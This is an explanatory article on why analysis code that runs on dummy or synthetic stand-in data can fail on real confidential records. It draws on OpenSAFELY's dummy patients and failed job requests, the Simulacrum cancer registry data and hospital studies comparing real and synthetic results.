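# When code that passes on synthetic stand-in data fails on real data

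## Writing code on artificial data and running it on real records

Hospitals, tax authorities, schools and statistical offices hold records about individual people that researchers would like to analyse but that must stay confidential. One way to allow the analysis is remote execution, in which the researcher sends code to the data holder, the code runs there, and only approved results come back. Because the researcher has to write the code without seeing the records, the data holder often supplies stand-in data, meaning any artificial data used in place of the real records to write and test the program. Increasingly, the code is written and tested by an agent, an AI model that writes code, runs it, reads the outcome and revises it by itself. Stand-in data never match the real records completely, so code that worked on the stand-in can fail on the records.

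### One analysis, step by step

Suppose an analyst wants to know how long patients of different ages stay on each ward of a large hospital. The hospital's table has one row per stay, with columns for the ward, the patient's age and the number of days. The hospital publishes a schema, which lists the tables, columns and data types. It may also publish a file of invented stays in the same layout. The analyst writes a script on an ordinary computer, runs it on the invented stays and fixes errors until the script finishes and its output looks reasonable.

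A second person may then read the code, but practice varies. The Bennett Institute in Oxford, which developed OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English medical records, requires researchers to post their code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, before it runs. When an AI model writes the program, the user may be the only person who reads it. *Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) relies on the user to check the code. Its example program is a few lines long, and a user who reads it can see that it counts empty costs as zero.

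The code then runs on the real records, usually in a trusted research environment, which is a secure computing system for approved analyses of confidential data. In the most common form, researchers work under strict supervision and without internet access (Raab 2026, *It does what it says on the tin*). In OpenSAFELY, the analyst never handles the records, and software runs the submitted code automatically.

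The last step is output checking, which means inspecting results for anything that could identify a person. The UK Data Service's *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026) requires two trained members of staff to examine every output from its most sensitive collections. Its rules of thumb for researchers using less sensitive data show what a checker looks for. No table cell may be based on only one or two cases, and researchers should avoid reporting a maximum or minimum, since that value may belong to a single record. If the table of hospital stays passes, the analyst receives it.

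### Why data holders work this way

Sharing a copy of the records with the names removed would be simpler, but it often fails to protect people. The Bennett Institute refuses to give out such extracts, arguing that patients often remain identifiable in them. Kokosi and Harron (2022), in *Synthetic data in medical research*, cite a study that identified patients by matching publicly available patient-level data with newspaper reports. Copies can also be passed on. In April 2026, reports emerged that overseas commercial platforms were listing participant data from UK Biobank, a British health research database, with the direct identifiers removed. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the case to argue that reviewing requests before granting access cannot control what happens to the data afterwards.

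There are also practical reasons to write code on synthetic data. Applications for access to real data take a long time, and Kokosi and Harron point out that researchers can write their code while they wait. According to Raab, trusted research environments are awkward to work in because they make it hard for colleagues to interpret results together.

The Bennett Institute also sees a scientific benefit. Analysts who cannot look at the real data are less tempted to adjust the analysis halfway through in response to what they find, which can bias results. The argument is strongest when the analyst starts with a hypothesis. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026) object in *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation* that research on school data often has to start with exploration, because so much depends on the particular classroom, and random data offer nothing to explore.

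The case is more direct for AI agents, because many of the strongest models run on their provider's computers, and any record that enters the model's input has left the data holder's control. An ordinary coding agent routinely sends data to the model, even when nobody asks it to read the data. Pawlak and colleagues explain that previews, printed values and error messages all go back to the model so that it can decide what to do next. The UK Data Service prohibits users from putting its data collections into online AI tools without prior written permission. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) applies a similar rule to MIMIC, a widely used family of hospital datasets. The data use agreement bars researchers from sending records to third parties, including through a programming interface, and PhysioNet strongly recommends models that run locally.

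A local model avoids sending private records to an outside one, but somebody has to run the hardware, and there are fewer models to choose from. *A Data-Isolated Agent Harness for Analytical Workflows* (Dahl, 2026) describes an alternative in which an outside model builds the analysis without the private records, and the finished procedure runs locally with no model involved. Stand-in data suit this approach because an agent works by trial and error, which it can do as readily on an artificial table as on a real one. The stand-in data must be safe to send to the outside model.

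### From an empty table to a near-copy

The most minimal stand-in is an empty database, which has the real tables and columns but no rows. A query with a misspelt column name fails on it immediately, as does a step that needs a table that no earlier step has produced. Dahl notes that a valid query will often return no rows, but the empty result still has column names and types, so an agent can build the next step on it. Anything that depends on the values can't be tested until the code runs on the real data.

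A written description of the columns gives some information about those values. Pawlak and colleagues describe a public table of 10,000 collisions between aircraft and wildlife in about four kilobytes of text. The description gives the range of each numeric column, the possible values of columns that have only a few, and three sample values for other text columns. It also records that 2,836 entries for aircraft speed are blank, which an empty database would not show. A programmer or a model can use the description to write code that allows for those blanks, but has no records to test the code on. The stored program does check that any later file contains the columns it needs. That check would catch a renamed column but not a change of units, so if the new file gave costs in thousands of dollars, the totals would be wrong.

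Dummy data have the right columns and types, but a program generates their values largely at random. They let the whole script run, including its joins, type conversions, charts and exported files. In *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026) give the example of ages drawn from a uniform distribution, which the programmer picked only because the testing software offered it. They also warn that the dummy data may lack outliers and new categories that appear in the real data. OpenSAFELY's *Limitations of native ehrQL dummy data* mentions random clinical codes that have a valid format but may not exist, so a later filter for a real diagnosis finds no match, and whatever the script does with matching patients goes untested.

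Synthetic data come from a statistical model fitted to the real records, and the simplest model treats every column separately. In NHS Digital's *Artificial data pilot*, a first program counts how often each value occurs in each column of English hospital records, leaving out patient identifiers and small counts. Once officials have approved the counts, a second program fills each field of an invented record with a value drawn at random from that field's column. The full files have a million rows and contain common values in roughly their true proportions, so researchers can test whether a script handles both. They cannot test logic that spans two columns, because the values in a record may not fit together. For example, according to the pilot's page, a 5-year-old may appear in geriatrics.

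This kind of gap can also produce false alarms. Raab, McCall and Cavin point out in *Four checks for low-fidelity synthetic data* that if dates of diagnosis and death are drawn independently, some synthetic people will be diagnosed after they die. A script that stops at impossible dates would stop on this data, although it might have run on the real records. Their remedy is to convert the two dates into a diagnosis date and a length of survival before generating the synthetic data.

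More ambitious synthetic data also keep relationships between columns, so if older patients have longer stays in the real data, they do in the synthetic data too. An analyst can then try out a regression and see plausible estimates. But the file contains only the relationships that its model captured. Turner and colleagues call the match between the model that made the data and the analysis run on them "congeniality", and they stress that no one can anticipate every analysis. Utility metrics, which score how closely synthetic data or their results match the real data, help only partly.

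Ito and colleagues had four researchers work on synthetic school data and then request validation, which in this field means running their code on the confidential data and releasing the cleared results. The researchers reported that on average only 36% of their synthetic findings held up. The sample was small and the privacy protection strict, so the figure is weak evidence about other datasets. Still, the code behind the findings that failed had presumably run without trouble. Turner and colleagues judge that synthetic data are usually not worth their cost for software testing alone, except where a program must preserve complicated relations, such as those between linked registers.

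### Likeness and privacy

Britain's Office for National Statistics, or ONS, proposed a six-level scale in 2019 that sets likeness against the risk of revealing someone.

| Level | What the data keep | Suggested use | Disclosure risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Column names and types | Very basic code testing | None |
| Valid | Also believable combinations within each record, and the kinds of error and missing value found in the original | Advanced code testing | Minimal |
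| Plausible | Also the approximate distribution of each column | Extended code testing | Non-negligible |
| Multivariate plausible | Also some relationships, loosely and for large areas | Teaching, trying out methods | High |
| Multivariate detailed | Closer relationships, including small areas and households | Teaching, trying out methods | Very high |
| Replica | Joint distributions, patterns of missing values, small areas | Replacing the real data, probably only inside a secure facility | Extremely high |

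Real products do not always fit these levels. The NHS file has the realistic columns of the plausible level but lacks the believable records required at the lower, valid level. A file's label does not help much either, because ONS uses "synthetic" only for the structural and valid levels, whereas Turner and colleagues would use it only for data whose model was fitted to individual records.

The privacy risk rises as synthetic data becomes more like the real data, because a model that reproduces detailed combinations of characteristics will tend to reproduce real people's entire records. ONS expects some real records to appear unchanged in such a file, even though a model generated every row. Raab and colleagues point out that when a single column contains one person's exact income, anyone who knows that figure can infer that the person is in the data. They recommend rounding such numbers,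 capping extreme values and merging or removing rare categories.

These precautions are sensible, but they remove much of what a programmer most needs to test. Programs tend to break on extreme values and rare categories, which also make individuals easiest to recognise. The data holder therefore deliberately creates part of the fidelity gap (any difference between stand-in and real data that can change what a program does).

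Some kinds of likeness are harder to reproduce than others, however. For code to transfer, Raab and colleagues ask that variable names match except for an added "synthetic" label, that category labels match except where groups have been merged, and that columns with missing values in the original also have them in the stand-in. None of this requires a model of how people's characteristics are related. A data holder could meet most of these conditions and still keep those relationships out of the file, which is broadly the policy in Britain. Raab reports that ADR UK, a publicly funded body that arranges research access to government records, recommends releasing synthetic data without relationships between variables.

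### A crash, a silent error and a disclosure

Three outcomes matter when the code runs on the real records. The hospital example, written here in Python with the pandas data library, shows them most clearly. Every stay in the stand-in `stays` table has a whole number of days, but in the real table the number is blank for patients who are still in hospital.

A crash is a run that stops with an error message before it produces its result:

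```python
stays["days"] = stays["days"].astype(int)
print(stays["days"].mean())
```

The first line converts the column to whole numbers, which works on the stand-in. In the real table the column contains a blank, which can't be converted to a whole number, so the program stops. The analyst loses time but at least knows about the problem. In other crashes the error message can include a value from a real record, so the message may need checking too. Dahl's system returns errors from the private run to the local user, not to the model.

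A silent error is a wrong result from code that finishes without an error message:

```python
long_stay = stays["days"] > 14
print(long_stay.mean())
```

This script is meant to print the share of patients who stayed more than two weeks. In pandas, a comparison with a blank returns false, so the script counts everyone still in hospital as a short stay, even a patient who has been there for a year. The blanks that stopped the first script make this one print a plausible but wrong fraction, without a warning.

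A disclosure is a result that reveals something about an identifiable person:

```python
mean_days = stays.groupby(["ward", "age"])["days"].mean()
print(mean_days)
```

The calculation is correct on both tables. But if the real stroke ward had only one patient aged 97, with a single completed stay, the group's "average" is that patient's length of stay. On the stand-in data, the same line of code prints averages that describe no real patient. An output checker who receives only the averages cannot tell which are based on one patient, and would have to ask for the counts.

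All three scripts pass on the stand-in, but this does not by itself show how they will run on the real records. Dahl cautions that even a successful run on private data shows only that the procedure executed on those inputs, and someone still has to assess the method. A pass on stand-in data is weaker evidence, because it predicts the real run only as well as the artificial data resemble the real data in the features that the program uses. The analyst usually cannot check this resemblance without access to the real records, so Raab and colleagues want data holders to document how the structure of each stand-in differs from the original, and how results from the two should be expected to differ.

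## OpenSAFELY: code tested on random dummy patients

OpenSAFELY offers unusually good evidence about dummy data because its users write all their code using such data, and the platform publishes a record of every run on real patient records. *OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The platform runs inside the data centres of TPP and EMIS, which supply record systems to general practices, and it reaches the records of more than 99% of people in England. It began with COVID-19 research, and NHS England's letter to practices, *Expansion of the OpenSAFELY secure COVID-19 research platform* (2025), announced a pilot on other diseases that lasts until 31 March 2027.

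### From a query to a result

A study begins with a dataset definition, a short program in the platform's own query language, ehrQL. The definition sets out which patients to include and which facts about each one to put in columns. To select everyone aged 65 or over and record their sex, the core of it takes four lines:

```python
dataset = create_dataset()
age = patients.age_on("2026-01-01")
dataset.define_population(age >= 65)
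dataset.sex = patients.sex
```

TPP and EMIS store their records differently, but the same definition runs on both. According to OpenSAFELY's *How to use dummy data in an ehrQL dataset definition*, the same command produces dummy patients on the researcher's computer and extracts real patients' records on the server.

The researcher then writes scripts, often in R or Python, that read the extracted file and produce tables and graphs. A project file lists every step, or "action", with the software it uses, the actions it depends on and the files it should create. The platform supplies the same software for the dummy and real runs, which removes one common cause of crashes. Nab and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 research projects with published code, in which 74% of the R files failed to run to the end. After the investigators repaired file paths and installed missing libraries,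 56% still failed.

According to *A comprehensive high cost drugs dataset from the NHS in England*, scripts are run on the real data once they run to completion on dummy data and pass the platform's tests. GitHub can repeat the dummy run automatically after every change to the code. Review by a colleague is optional, so for some code the dummy run may be the main test before it runs on the real records.

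To start the real run, the researcher picks actions on a website, and each action that runs on real data becomes a job. Labels in the project file determine which outputs the researcher may see afterwards. Nobody on the research team can open a "highly sensitive" file, such as the extracted table with one row per patient; they can only run more code on it. "Moderately sensitive" files hold aggregated results, which approved researchers can view inside the secure environment with a tool called Airlock. According to OpenSAFELY's *Jobs site*, output checkers must clear a file before it leaves the server, and NHS England must approve it before the team shares it widely.

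The public page for each request gives only the names of the actions, the version of the code, the running time and, for a failed job, usually a one-line error message.

### How ehrQL invents patients

ehrQL reads the dataset definition and invents patients who satisfy it, ten of them unless the researcher asks for more. In OpenSAFELY's *Generate a dummy dataset*, the example definition asks for people between 18 and 80. All ten invented patients are in that age range, but four have an unknown sex, three are intersex, three are male and none is female. Three have no recorded clinical event. The values are random, though the program always starts from the same seed, so repeated runs of one definition give the same patients.

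The dummy data that ehrQL generates has the correct columns, data types and categories, and some of its logic is correct too. No patient has a clinical event before birth or after death. The older generator, part of the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY Cohort Extractor* (2020), could produce a patient who died before being born, because it drew each variable independently from a distribution that researchers specified. However, a researcher who knew that 5% of patients had a condition could specify 5%, whereas ehrQL needs no such information and is not designed to match real proportions.

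OpenSAFELY's *What is dummy data?* warns that dummy data are often "cleaner" than the real data and may not reproduce real trends. For example, every stay at an address in the dummy table starts before it ends, and both dates fall within the patient's life. Real address records may start before the patient was born or end before they start. A script that subtracts the start date from the end date would run without an error message on both, giving sensible durations for the dummy patients but some negative ones for the real patients.

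Unless the definition rules it out, a dummy patient may receive a COVID-19 vaccine before 2020. OpenSAFELY notes that the real data could contain such a record too, so a researcher who sees one in the dummy data shouldn't dismiss it as an accident of the generator. The dummy data omits real relationships by design, such as the one between obesity and diabetes. Nab and colleagues explain that the generator never uses the real records, which eliminates the privacy risk but also makes the dummy data useless for judging whether a study is feasible.

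A less obvious weakness is that the generator builds patients to fit the definition, even if the definition is wrong. If a researcher studying women selects men by accident, ehrQL supplies ten men and the analysis runs. It also supplies ten patients whether the real population would be a dozen people or ten million. Mistakes in codelists, the lists of clinical codes that define a condition, can go unnoticed in the same way. Nab and colleagues describe how lists go out of date as coding systems change. The NHS dictionary of medicines changes every week. They also note that Excel can round off the last digits of long codes, making them unusable. On the real data, a damaged list would find too few patients without warning.

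Column names stay correct only while the database layout is stable. *What we learned when we took OpenSAFELY from GP data to schools* reports that the Bennett Institute has adapted ehrQL for records of pupils and teachers and reproduced real education research with dummy data. The pilot on real school data uses a more direct extraction tool instead, because the database layout is still changing and a full query layer isn't yet worth building. Schools also have no equivalent of the standard clinical codes, and categories vary between schools.

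### Jobs that failed on the real records

One well-documented failure comes from a Bennett Institute team exploring records of Pharmacy First, a service in which pharmacists treat some common conditions. Pharmacies were starting to send structured records to general practices, and the team wrote on the project's OpenSAFELY *Workspace* page that it did not know how the data would look or which codes pharmacies would use.

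In OpenSAFELY job request 23671, four of the five jobs succeeded, including the extraction of the patient-level tables. The fifth, an R script that counted Pharmacy First codes, ran out of memory at the 128 GB limit. The whole request took more than 18 hours. The researcher reran the script by itself from a newer version of the code (request 23699), and it hit the same limit after 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researcher then divided the work among three smaller scripts and added a fourth to combine their results. This version finished in just under nine hours (request 23700).

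The public pages do not give the size of the extracted table or the operation that used up the memory. Since dividing the work solved the problem, the original script probably held too much data in memory at once, which is easy to do in R because it normally loads whole tables. Ten dummy patients could not have revealed this, and a thousand probably wouldn't have either. A dummy table with many millions of rows might have, but the researcher would have needed a very large computer and a good guess at the number of rows, and this team was running the jobs partly to find out what the data contained.

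A project on winter pressures in general practice took longer to get past the same limit. In OpenSAFELY request 24224, three actions with names ending in "test" succeeded on the real database. The full pre-processing step then ran out of memory after 20 minutes in OpenSAFELY request 24309, and a later action that needed its output never started. A revised version failed in OpenSAFELY request 24323. The "test" form of the step, run from the same version of the code, finished in seven minutes in OpenSAFELY request 24332.

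The researcher next split the step into one part for practices and one for patients. Both parts ran out of memory in OpenSAFELY request 24391, which took more than nine hours. At least seven requests failed at 128 GB, each with a different version of the code. Eventually the researcher also split the practice-level work by group of measures, and all eight jobs in OpenSAFELY's record of that version succeeded in 45 minutes.

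The project file is too large for the public page to display, so we can't tell from the page how the "test" actions differed from the full ones. They may have used fewer patients or a shorter period. If so, the researcher had already tried the code on real values, which is a stronger test than any dummy data, and still could not tell that the full run would fail. Dummy data could have exposed the problem only if there had been nearly as much of it as there was real data.

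In OpenSAFELY request 7856, which used the older tool, the extraction stopped before any analysis script had started. According to the page, the error code probably means a lack of memory. The project file set the dummy population at 1,000, and the page does not give the size of the real one. Here too, the dummy run could have tested the logic of the extraction but not the memory it would need.

Other faults are harder to diagnose from outside. OpenSAFELY request 25945 was supposed to draw line graphs, but it ended after 35 seconds because the system found no files with the expected names. The script may have saved its graphs under the wrong name, a mistake that a dummy run of the same action should have revealed. Or the real table may have had nothing left to plot after filtering, which dummy data might well have hidden. The error message refers the researcher to the private log for details.

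OpenSAFELY request 24212 took 2 hours and 48 minutes. One job succeeded, and another stopped with the message that something had gone wrong with the database. A local run on dummy data never connects to that database, so it could not have revealed a fault there. An action with the same name succeeded in the later request 24224, but the code had changed in between, and the public pages don't show whether the researcher fixed a query or the database recovered.

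Sometimes there is almost no information about why a job failed. In OpenSAFELY request 23757, an ehrQL action failed with the message "Job exited with an error", and two later actions that needed its output could not start. The visible project file shows only which program ran and where its results should have gone. The cause could be anything from an unexpected value to a lack of disk space, so nobody outside the project can judge whether better dummy data would have helped.

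OpenSAFELY's *Event log* lists 25 requests that started between 4 and 12 September 2025, of which 11 failed, 13 succeeded (one in a test environment) and one was still running. OpenSAFELY's *Logs* for the Bennett Institute alone list 25 requests from a week in June 2026, of which one failed, 21 succeeded and three had nothing to do. The September list also covers other organisations. In it, 4 of the institute's 12 requests failed, compared with 7 of the other 13. These samples are too small to show whether the platform or its users improved.

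They also don't show how often dummy data let a fault through. A request counts as failed when any of its jobs fails, and one request that failed in September had completed 222 of its 224 jobs. OpenSAFELY also records a job as failed when a user cancels it. In another failed request, the server could not fetch the code from GitHub, so the analysis never reached the data. A script that finishes with a wrong answer still counts as a success.

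### Finding the fault without seeing the patients

After a crash, the researcher opens the job's log in Airlock. OpenSAFELY's *Log File Security Policy* limits the view to the last 10 kilobytes, typically a few hundred lines. This is often enough because error messages usually come at the end of a log. Support staff can provide the full file in exceptional cases. For ehrQL actions, the log also shows how long each query took, which helps when a job is slow.

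The policy bans commands that display part of a table or the value of a single cell when the code runs on real patient data, so researchers can't start by printing some rows, as most programmers would. They may use these commands on dummy data but must remove them before sending the code to GitHub. Nab and colleagues acknowledge that problems can be harder and slower to solve without direct contact with the data.

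Researchers can still ask for aggregated information. For example, if a script fails while calculating the time between two dates, the researcher can write another action that counts the blank dates, future dates and pairs in the wrong order, and then read the counts in Airlock. Each check requires another job, and the researcher may have to wait for the server.

Counts matter even more for silent errors, because these leave no message in the log. The Bennett Institute's *Messy Data to Meaningful Insights* advises on how to look for them. The platform replaces placeholder dates such as 31 December 9999 with blanks and removes a few duplicate death records, but leaves most other cleaning decisions to the analyst. About one person in five has no ethnicity in their general practice record, and a script that drops incomplete rows would run normally but lose all of those people. Diagnoses are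 rarely complete in the outpatient data because of the way the NHS pays for outpatient care, so a count of them could be far too low.

The institute recommends checking how much data is missing and whether this differs between groups of patients or over time. It also suggests looking at the distribution of each variable, the relationships between variables and sudden shifts in recording. Some errors, such as a body mass index of 200, are visible in one column, while others, such as a pregnant patient over 80, appear only when the analyst combines columns. The institute suggests asking a clinician about unusual values that may be real, such as an age of 115. If many values look wrong, the analyst should check that the codelist is current, compare the results with published figures and have a colleague review the code.

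These checks happen on the real data, after the code has passed on the dummy data. This slightly conflicts with the institute's argument that analysts who can't see the data are less tempted to adjust their methods. The institute's answer is to agree on cleaning rules in advance, such as an upper limit on age, though it accepts that this isn't always practical. The public record of runs also makes later changes visible.

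### What the remedies can test

A researcher who knows about a problem in the real data can add it to the dummy data by hand. The simplest way is to generate a dataset with ehrQL, edit the file and supply it in place of the automatic one. The researcher might blank out a fifth of the ethnicity values or replace random clinical codes with real ones, then run the analysis scripts to see how the changes affect them.

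But when ehrQL receives a finished dataset, it checks only the columns, types and categories and does not run the dataset definition. OpenSAFELY's *Provide a dummy dataset* shows the danger with a definition that asks for patients both under 18 and over 80. The automatic generator stops with an error because no date of birth can satisfy both conditions. With a supplied dataset, the same definition passes, and so does a dataset that includes a two-year-old in a study of adults.

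Custom dummy tables avoid this problem. They imitate the tables in the database, such as a table with one row per prescription, and ehrQL runs the definition on them. A researcher can include an address whose end date is before its start date and see which address the definition selects. ehrQL will create the first version of the tables, but somebody has to think of the faults and add them. If nobody on the team knows that real addresses can have such dates, the custom tables will probably be as clean as the automatic ones.

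OpenSAFELY also lets researchers write tests for the dataset definition. In its *How to test your dataset definition*, the researcher invents a few patients and states what the definition should return for each. One patient has asthma prescriptions from 2010, 2020 and June 2023. The study looks back from 31 March 2023, so the latest relevant prescription is the one from 2020. Another patient has no prescriptions, and a third is too young for the study. If the definition returns something else, ehrQL prints the expected and actual values. The tests can run every time the definition does.

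These invented patients can have histories that the automatic generator avoids. The guide's first example, perhaps by accident, is a child born in 2020 with a prescription from 2010. ehrQL warns about test values that break a column's known rules, such as a missing date of birth, but the researcher can ignore the warning and run the test anyway. The main weakness is that the same person often chooses the patients, the expected answers and the definition, so one misunderstanding of the data may affect all three. The tests also cover only the extraction. The Pharmacy First team had attached tests to the definition behind its code counts, and the extraction succeeded, but the tests did not cover the R script that ran out of memory.

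To find problems of scale, the researcher can ask ehrQL for more dummy patients. OpenSAFELY's example raises the number from ten to 1,000 and includes a warning that larger populations take longer to generate. A thousand patients may be enough to expose a very slow loop, but the real database has tens of millions, many with long histories.

A run on a sample of the real database would be a much better test than a run on dummy data. An older version of OpenSAFELY's *Job server* documentation described a choice between the full database and a sample of about 20%. The current instructions for setting up a workspace do not mention this choice. The sample came from an arbitrary selection of general practices, and OpenSAFELY did not guarantee that it was representative, so it could miss a local coding habit or a rare condition. A script whose memory use grows in proportion to the number of patients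 could also run successfully in 30 GB on a fifth of the database, then need 150 GB for all of it and fail at the 128 GB limit.

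## Cancer registry and hospital studies: code written on realistic synthetic patients

OpenSAFELY's dummy patients resemble real ones in little more than the layout of their records. Programmers who work with England's cancer registry can test their code on more realistic data. The registry, a database called the Cancer Analysis System, covers more than 98% of people diagnosed with and treated for cancer in England. Anyone can download its synthetic version, Simulacrum, for free. According to Health Data Insight's *Available data*, the latest release has 1,871,605 synthetic patients with diagnoses from 2016 to 2019, with records of their tumours, chemotherapy, radiotherapy and genetic tests.

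Health Data Insight's *Background* traces the idea to a conversation in 2014. Matt Williams, a cancer doctor, wanted a public, anonymous version of the registry that people could use to write queries, which someone with access could then run on the real registry. Health Data Insight, whose analysts have that access, built the public version with support from the drug company AstraZeneca and the health data company IQVIA.

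### How Simulacrum is made

The company starts from registry records without names or other direct identifiers. It uses computation and medical knowledge to work out which characteristics are related, such as age and type of cancer. It then counts patients in groups that share the related characteristics, and every group must contain at least 50 people. To create a synthetic patient, a program draws each value at random from the counts for the relevant group. Health Data Insight's *Synthetic data generation method* warns that the minimum group size may make records of rarer cancers look unrealistic.

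*Leveraging Synthetic Data to Facilitate Research* (Kafatos, Levy and colleagues, 2025) identifies the model as a Bayesian network, in which each characteristic depends directly on only a few others. A small network might draw a patient's age and sex, then a type of cancer based on both, then a stage based on the type. If the network has no direct link between age and stage, the synthetic data will reproduce only the part of their relationship that comes through the type of cancer.

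Simple counts in Simulacrum are therefore more accurate than complicated ones. Health Data Insight's *Limitations* gives the number of stage four breast cancers as an example of an accurate count, and the number of those patients who also received a certain drug and survived for more than 90 days as an example of a more approximate one. Some combinations are plainly wrong. Simulacrum contains more men with ovarian cancer than the registry does, according to NHS England's *Characteristics of the Simulacrum and how it can be used*.

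Simulacrum also leaves out the linked Hospital Episode Statistics, which record hospital admissions and surgery. Code that counts operations or nights in hospital has no synthetic table to run on, so it is first tested on the real data.

### Handing over the code

A researcher with finished code can ask the registry's staff to run it. OpenSAFELY's software runs code automatically, but a registry analyst has to understand the code, run it and check the results. NHS England's *Developing code using Simulacrum for a data release request* therefore asks for comments in the code and recommends an analysis plan. As of 2025 the service was free if the work took less than three hours.

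NHS England staff adjust code written on Simulacrum before they run it on the cancer registry, according to *simulacrumWorkflowR* (Skelmose, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025). NHS England's *Guide to using the Simulacrum to support NDRS data requests* describes the two databases as having the same layout, but Simulacrum has a simplified structure, and the registry keeps changing and has some details that aren't public. The staff also bring the code into line with their own practices.

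Some differences would cause a crash. The registry runs on Oracle database software, but Oracle is difficult to set up, so Skelmose and colleagues wrote a package that lets researchers test their queries in a simpler system called SQLite. To return only the first ten rows, a SQLite query ends with `LIMIT 10`, which Oracle does not accept. An example query in Health Data Insight's *User Guidance*, which lists the most common drug treatments for lung cancer, also ends with `LIMIT 10`. That query links two tables. In the older release of Simulacrum, the same query would have to link four, so a script written for one release will not run on the other without changes.

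A difference in coverage is more dangerous because it may not produce an error message. Simulacrum covers four years of diagnoses, while the registry goes back to 1971. A query that counts breast cancer patients without specifying years would look right on Simulacrum but could return far too many patients from the registry. Skelmose and colleagues tell users to add the dates themselves. An analyst who knows the registry would probably notice missing dates, but the analyst's edits are new code that nobody has tested on Simulacrum.

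### Eighteen projects

Kafatos and colleagues followed 18 projects that researchers at the drug company Amgen carried out between 2021 and 2024 under a closer arrangement. Amgen set the research questions and wrote some of the simpler programs. IQVIA's programmers wrote and tested most of the code on Simulacrum. Health Data Insight's analysts ran the code on the registry and released the results after masking small numbers.

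The analysts needed 25 code-running sessions in all. Twelve projects finished after one session, five after two and one after three. For the 13 projects with a known start date for coding, the time from that date to the final release of data averaged 2.3 months and ranged from 22 days to 5.4 months. Of those, the seven that needed one session took about 1.4 months on average and the six that needed more took about 3.4. The extra sessions may not explain the whole difference, since a complicated project is likely to take longer anyway.

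Projects went back for another session for three reasons. Sometimes the first results led the researchers to refine the analysis, for example by changing how they defined a line of therapy (a patient's first course of treatment, second course and so on). Sometimes they wanted to present the results differently, such as by adjusting a graph. In other cases, somebody had found an error in the code during or after a session. Kafatos and colleagues don't report how many of the seven extra sessions each reason accounts for.

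The first reason sometimes overlaps with the third. A program has to infer lines of therapy from drug names and dates, and a rule that gives tidy results on synthetic treatment histories may split one real course of treatment into two. In *Process Mining and Synthetic Health Data*, Bullward, Aljebreen and Coles (2023) reconstructed the order of events in Simulacrum patients' care. The sequences looked plausible, but some problems in the data were artefacts of how Simulacrum was created. They advise researchers to check their findings with analysts who can see the real records.

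A project could finish in one session even if its code failed at first. Experts from IQVIA, who could include programmers, statisticians and clinicians, sat with the analysts and reviewed the aggregated outputs as they appeared. Sessions usually lasted two to eight hours, which left time to fix a crash and try again. Kafatos and colleagues say that projects finished in one session partly because the experts could predict problems and resolve them quickly. They say these problems often arose because Simulacrum had missed some statistical property of the registry. OpenSAFELY would list each retry as a separate request, so the two sets of figures can't show which kind of stand-in data leads to fewer crashes.

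The experts also gave some protection against silent errors, since a clinician would probably object if patients with advanced lung cancer appeared to live for ten years on average. But if a faulty link between tables lost a tenth of the patients at random, the survival figures would still look reasonable. The study counts only the errors that somebody found, so we can't tell from it how many wrong results the projects released.

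The study also had no comparison group of projects that worked without synthetic data, so it's unclear how much time Simulacrum saved, or whether dummy data with the same columns would have done as well. Kafatos and colleagues acknowledge the missing comparison, and explain that access rules differ between data holders and few publish their timelines. The authors work for Amgen, IQVIA, Health Data Insight and the registry, which all had a part in the arrangement. They do report, though, that projects did not get faster over the three years, even though the teams came to know the data and reused code. The authors suspect that the projects varied too much in complexity, which they did not measure.

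Kafatos and colleagues warn that Simulacrum is less reliable for specialised groups of patients and for analyses that draw on many variables from different tables. It also matches the registry less closely over time, because the registry is updated and Simulacrum stays the same. Both problems make it harder to write code that runs without corrections. Still, a project on Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer that Simulacrum probably represents poorly, finished in a single session less than a month after coding began. This is only one project, but it suggests that code may not need very realistic patients if the tables and columns match the registry's.

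### The same analysis on real and synthetic patients

Several hospital studies compare synthetic results with real ones, which the 18-project study does not do. The most detailed, from 2020 and 2021, tested software from MDClone, an Israeli company. Unlike Simulacrum, which is one fixed database for all users, MDClone makes a new synthetic table for each study. The researcher chooses the patients and columns in a query tool, and the software builds synthetic patients from the matching real records. It hides values that only a few patients share. Because the selection happens on the real records, these studies test the statistical analysis but not the code that extracts the data.

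In *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* (2020), Reiner Benaim, Almog and colleagues repeated five studies at Rambam, a 1,000-bed hospital in Haifa. They analysed each real dataset and five synthetic versions of it, and for three of the studies they generated 1,000 synthetic versions to see how much the results varied. None of the authors lists an affiliation with MDClone.

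| Study | Real patients | Agreement | Where the synthetic results were off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach-protecting drugs for patients on blood thinners | 12,188 | Practically identical where the software hid nothing | Up to 10.5 percentage points in two small surgical groups |
| Delay before treatment for a heart attack | 597 | No added risk from a delay of over 90 minutes in either | Estimated effect of age varied between versions |
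| Blood urea and death after heart failure | 4,590 | Higher urea went with higher mortality in both | Added risk slightly too low |
| Kidney injury after MRI or CT scans with contrast agents | 718 MRI, 12,592 CT | Stable rates in the large CT group | Rates too low for diabetic MRI patients in all five versions |
| Low blood sugar with two types of insulin | 4,677 | Same insulin riskier for patients with low albumin in all 1,000 versions | Average error of 0.6 percentage points or less |

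This is good agreement for a researcher who wants to know roughly what to expect. Reiner Benaim and colleagues also point out that even the poor estimates for diabetic MRI patients fell within the 95% confidence limits of the real result. But this is a weak test for small groups. Each MRI subgroup had only about 20 cases of kidney injury, so its confidence interval was wide enough to include synthetic estimates that were far off.

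*Spot the difference* (Foraker, Yu and colleagues, 2020), whose authors include MDClone staff, tried three kinds of analysis at an American hospital system and found similar agreement between real and synthetic data. Among 410 injured children in intensive care, sicker children had more alarms from their bedside monitors, with a correlation of 0.34 in both datasets. Yearly chlamydia rates differed between the datasets by at most 4.3 cases per 100,000 people.

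In the third analysis, the team trained a model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from 169 characteristics of 643 patients who developed it and 1,286 who did not. They tested it on real patients left out of training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.892 after training on synthetic data and 0.887 after training on real data. The training code worked on both, but a good score doesn't show that the synthetic records make medical sense. *Synthetic but Not Realistic* (Kuo, Gallego and Jorm, 2026) criticises the field for relying on predictive performance and statistical similarity, which do not reflect clinical validity.

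### Extreme values and small places

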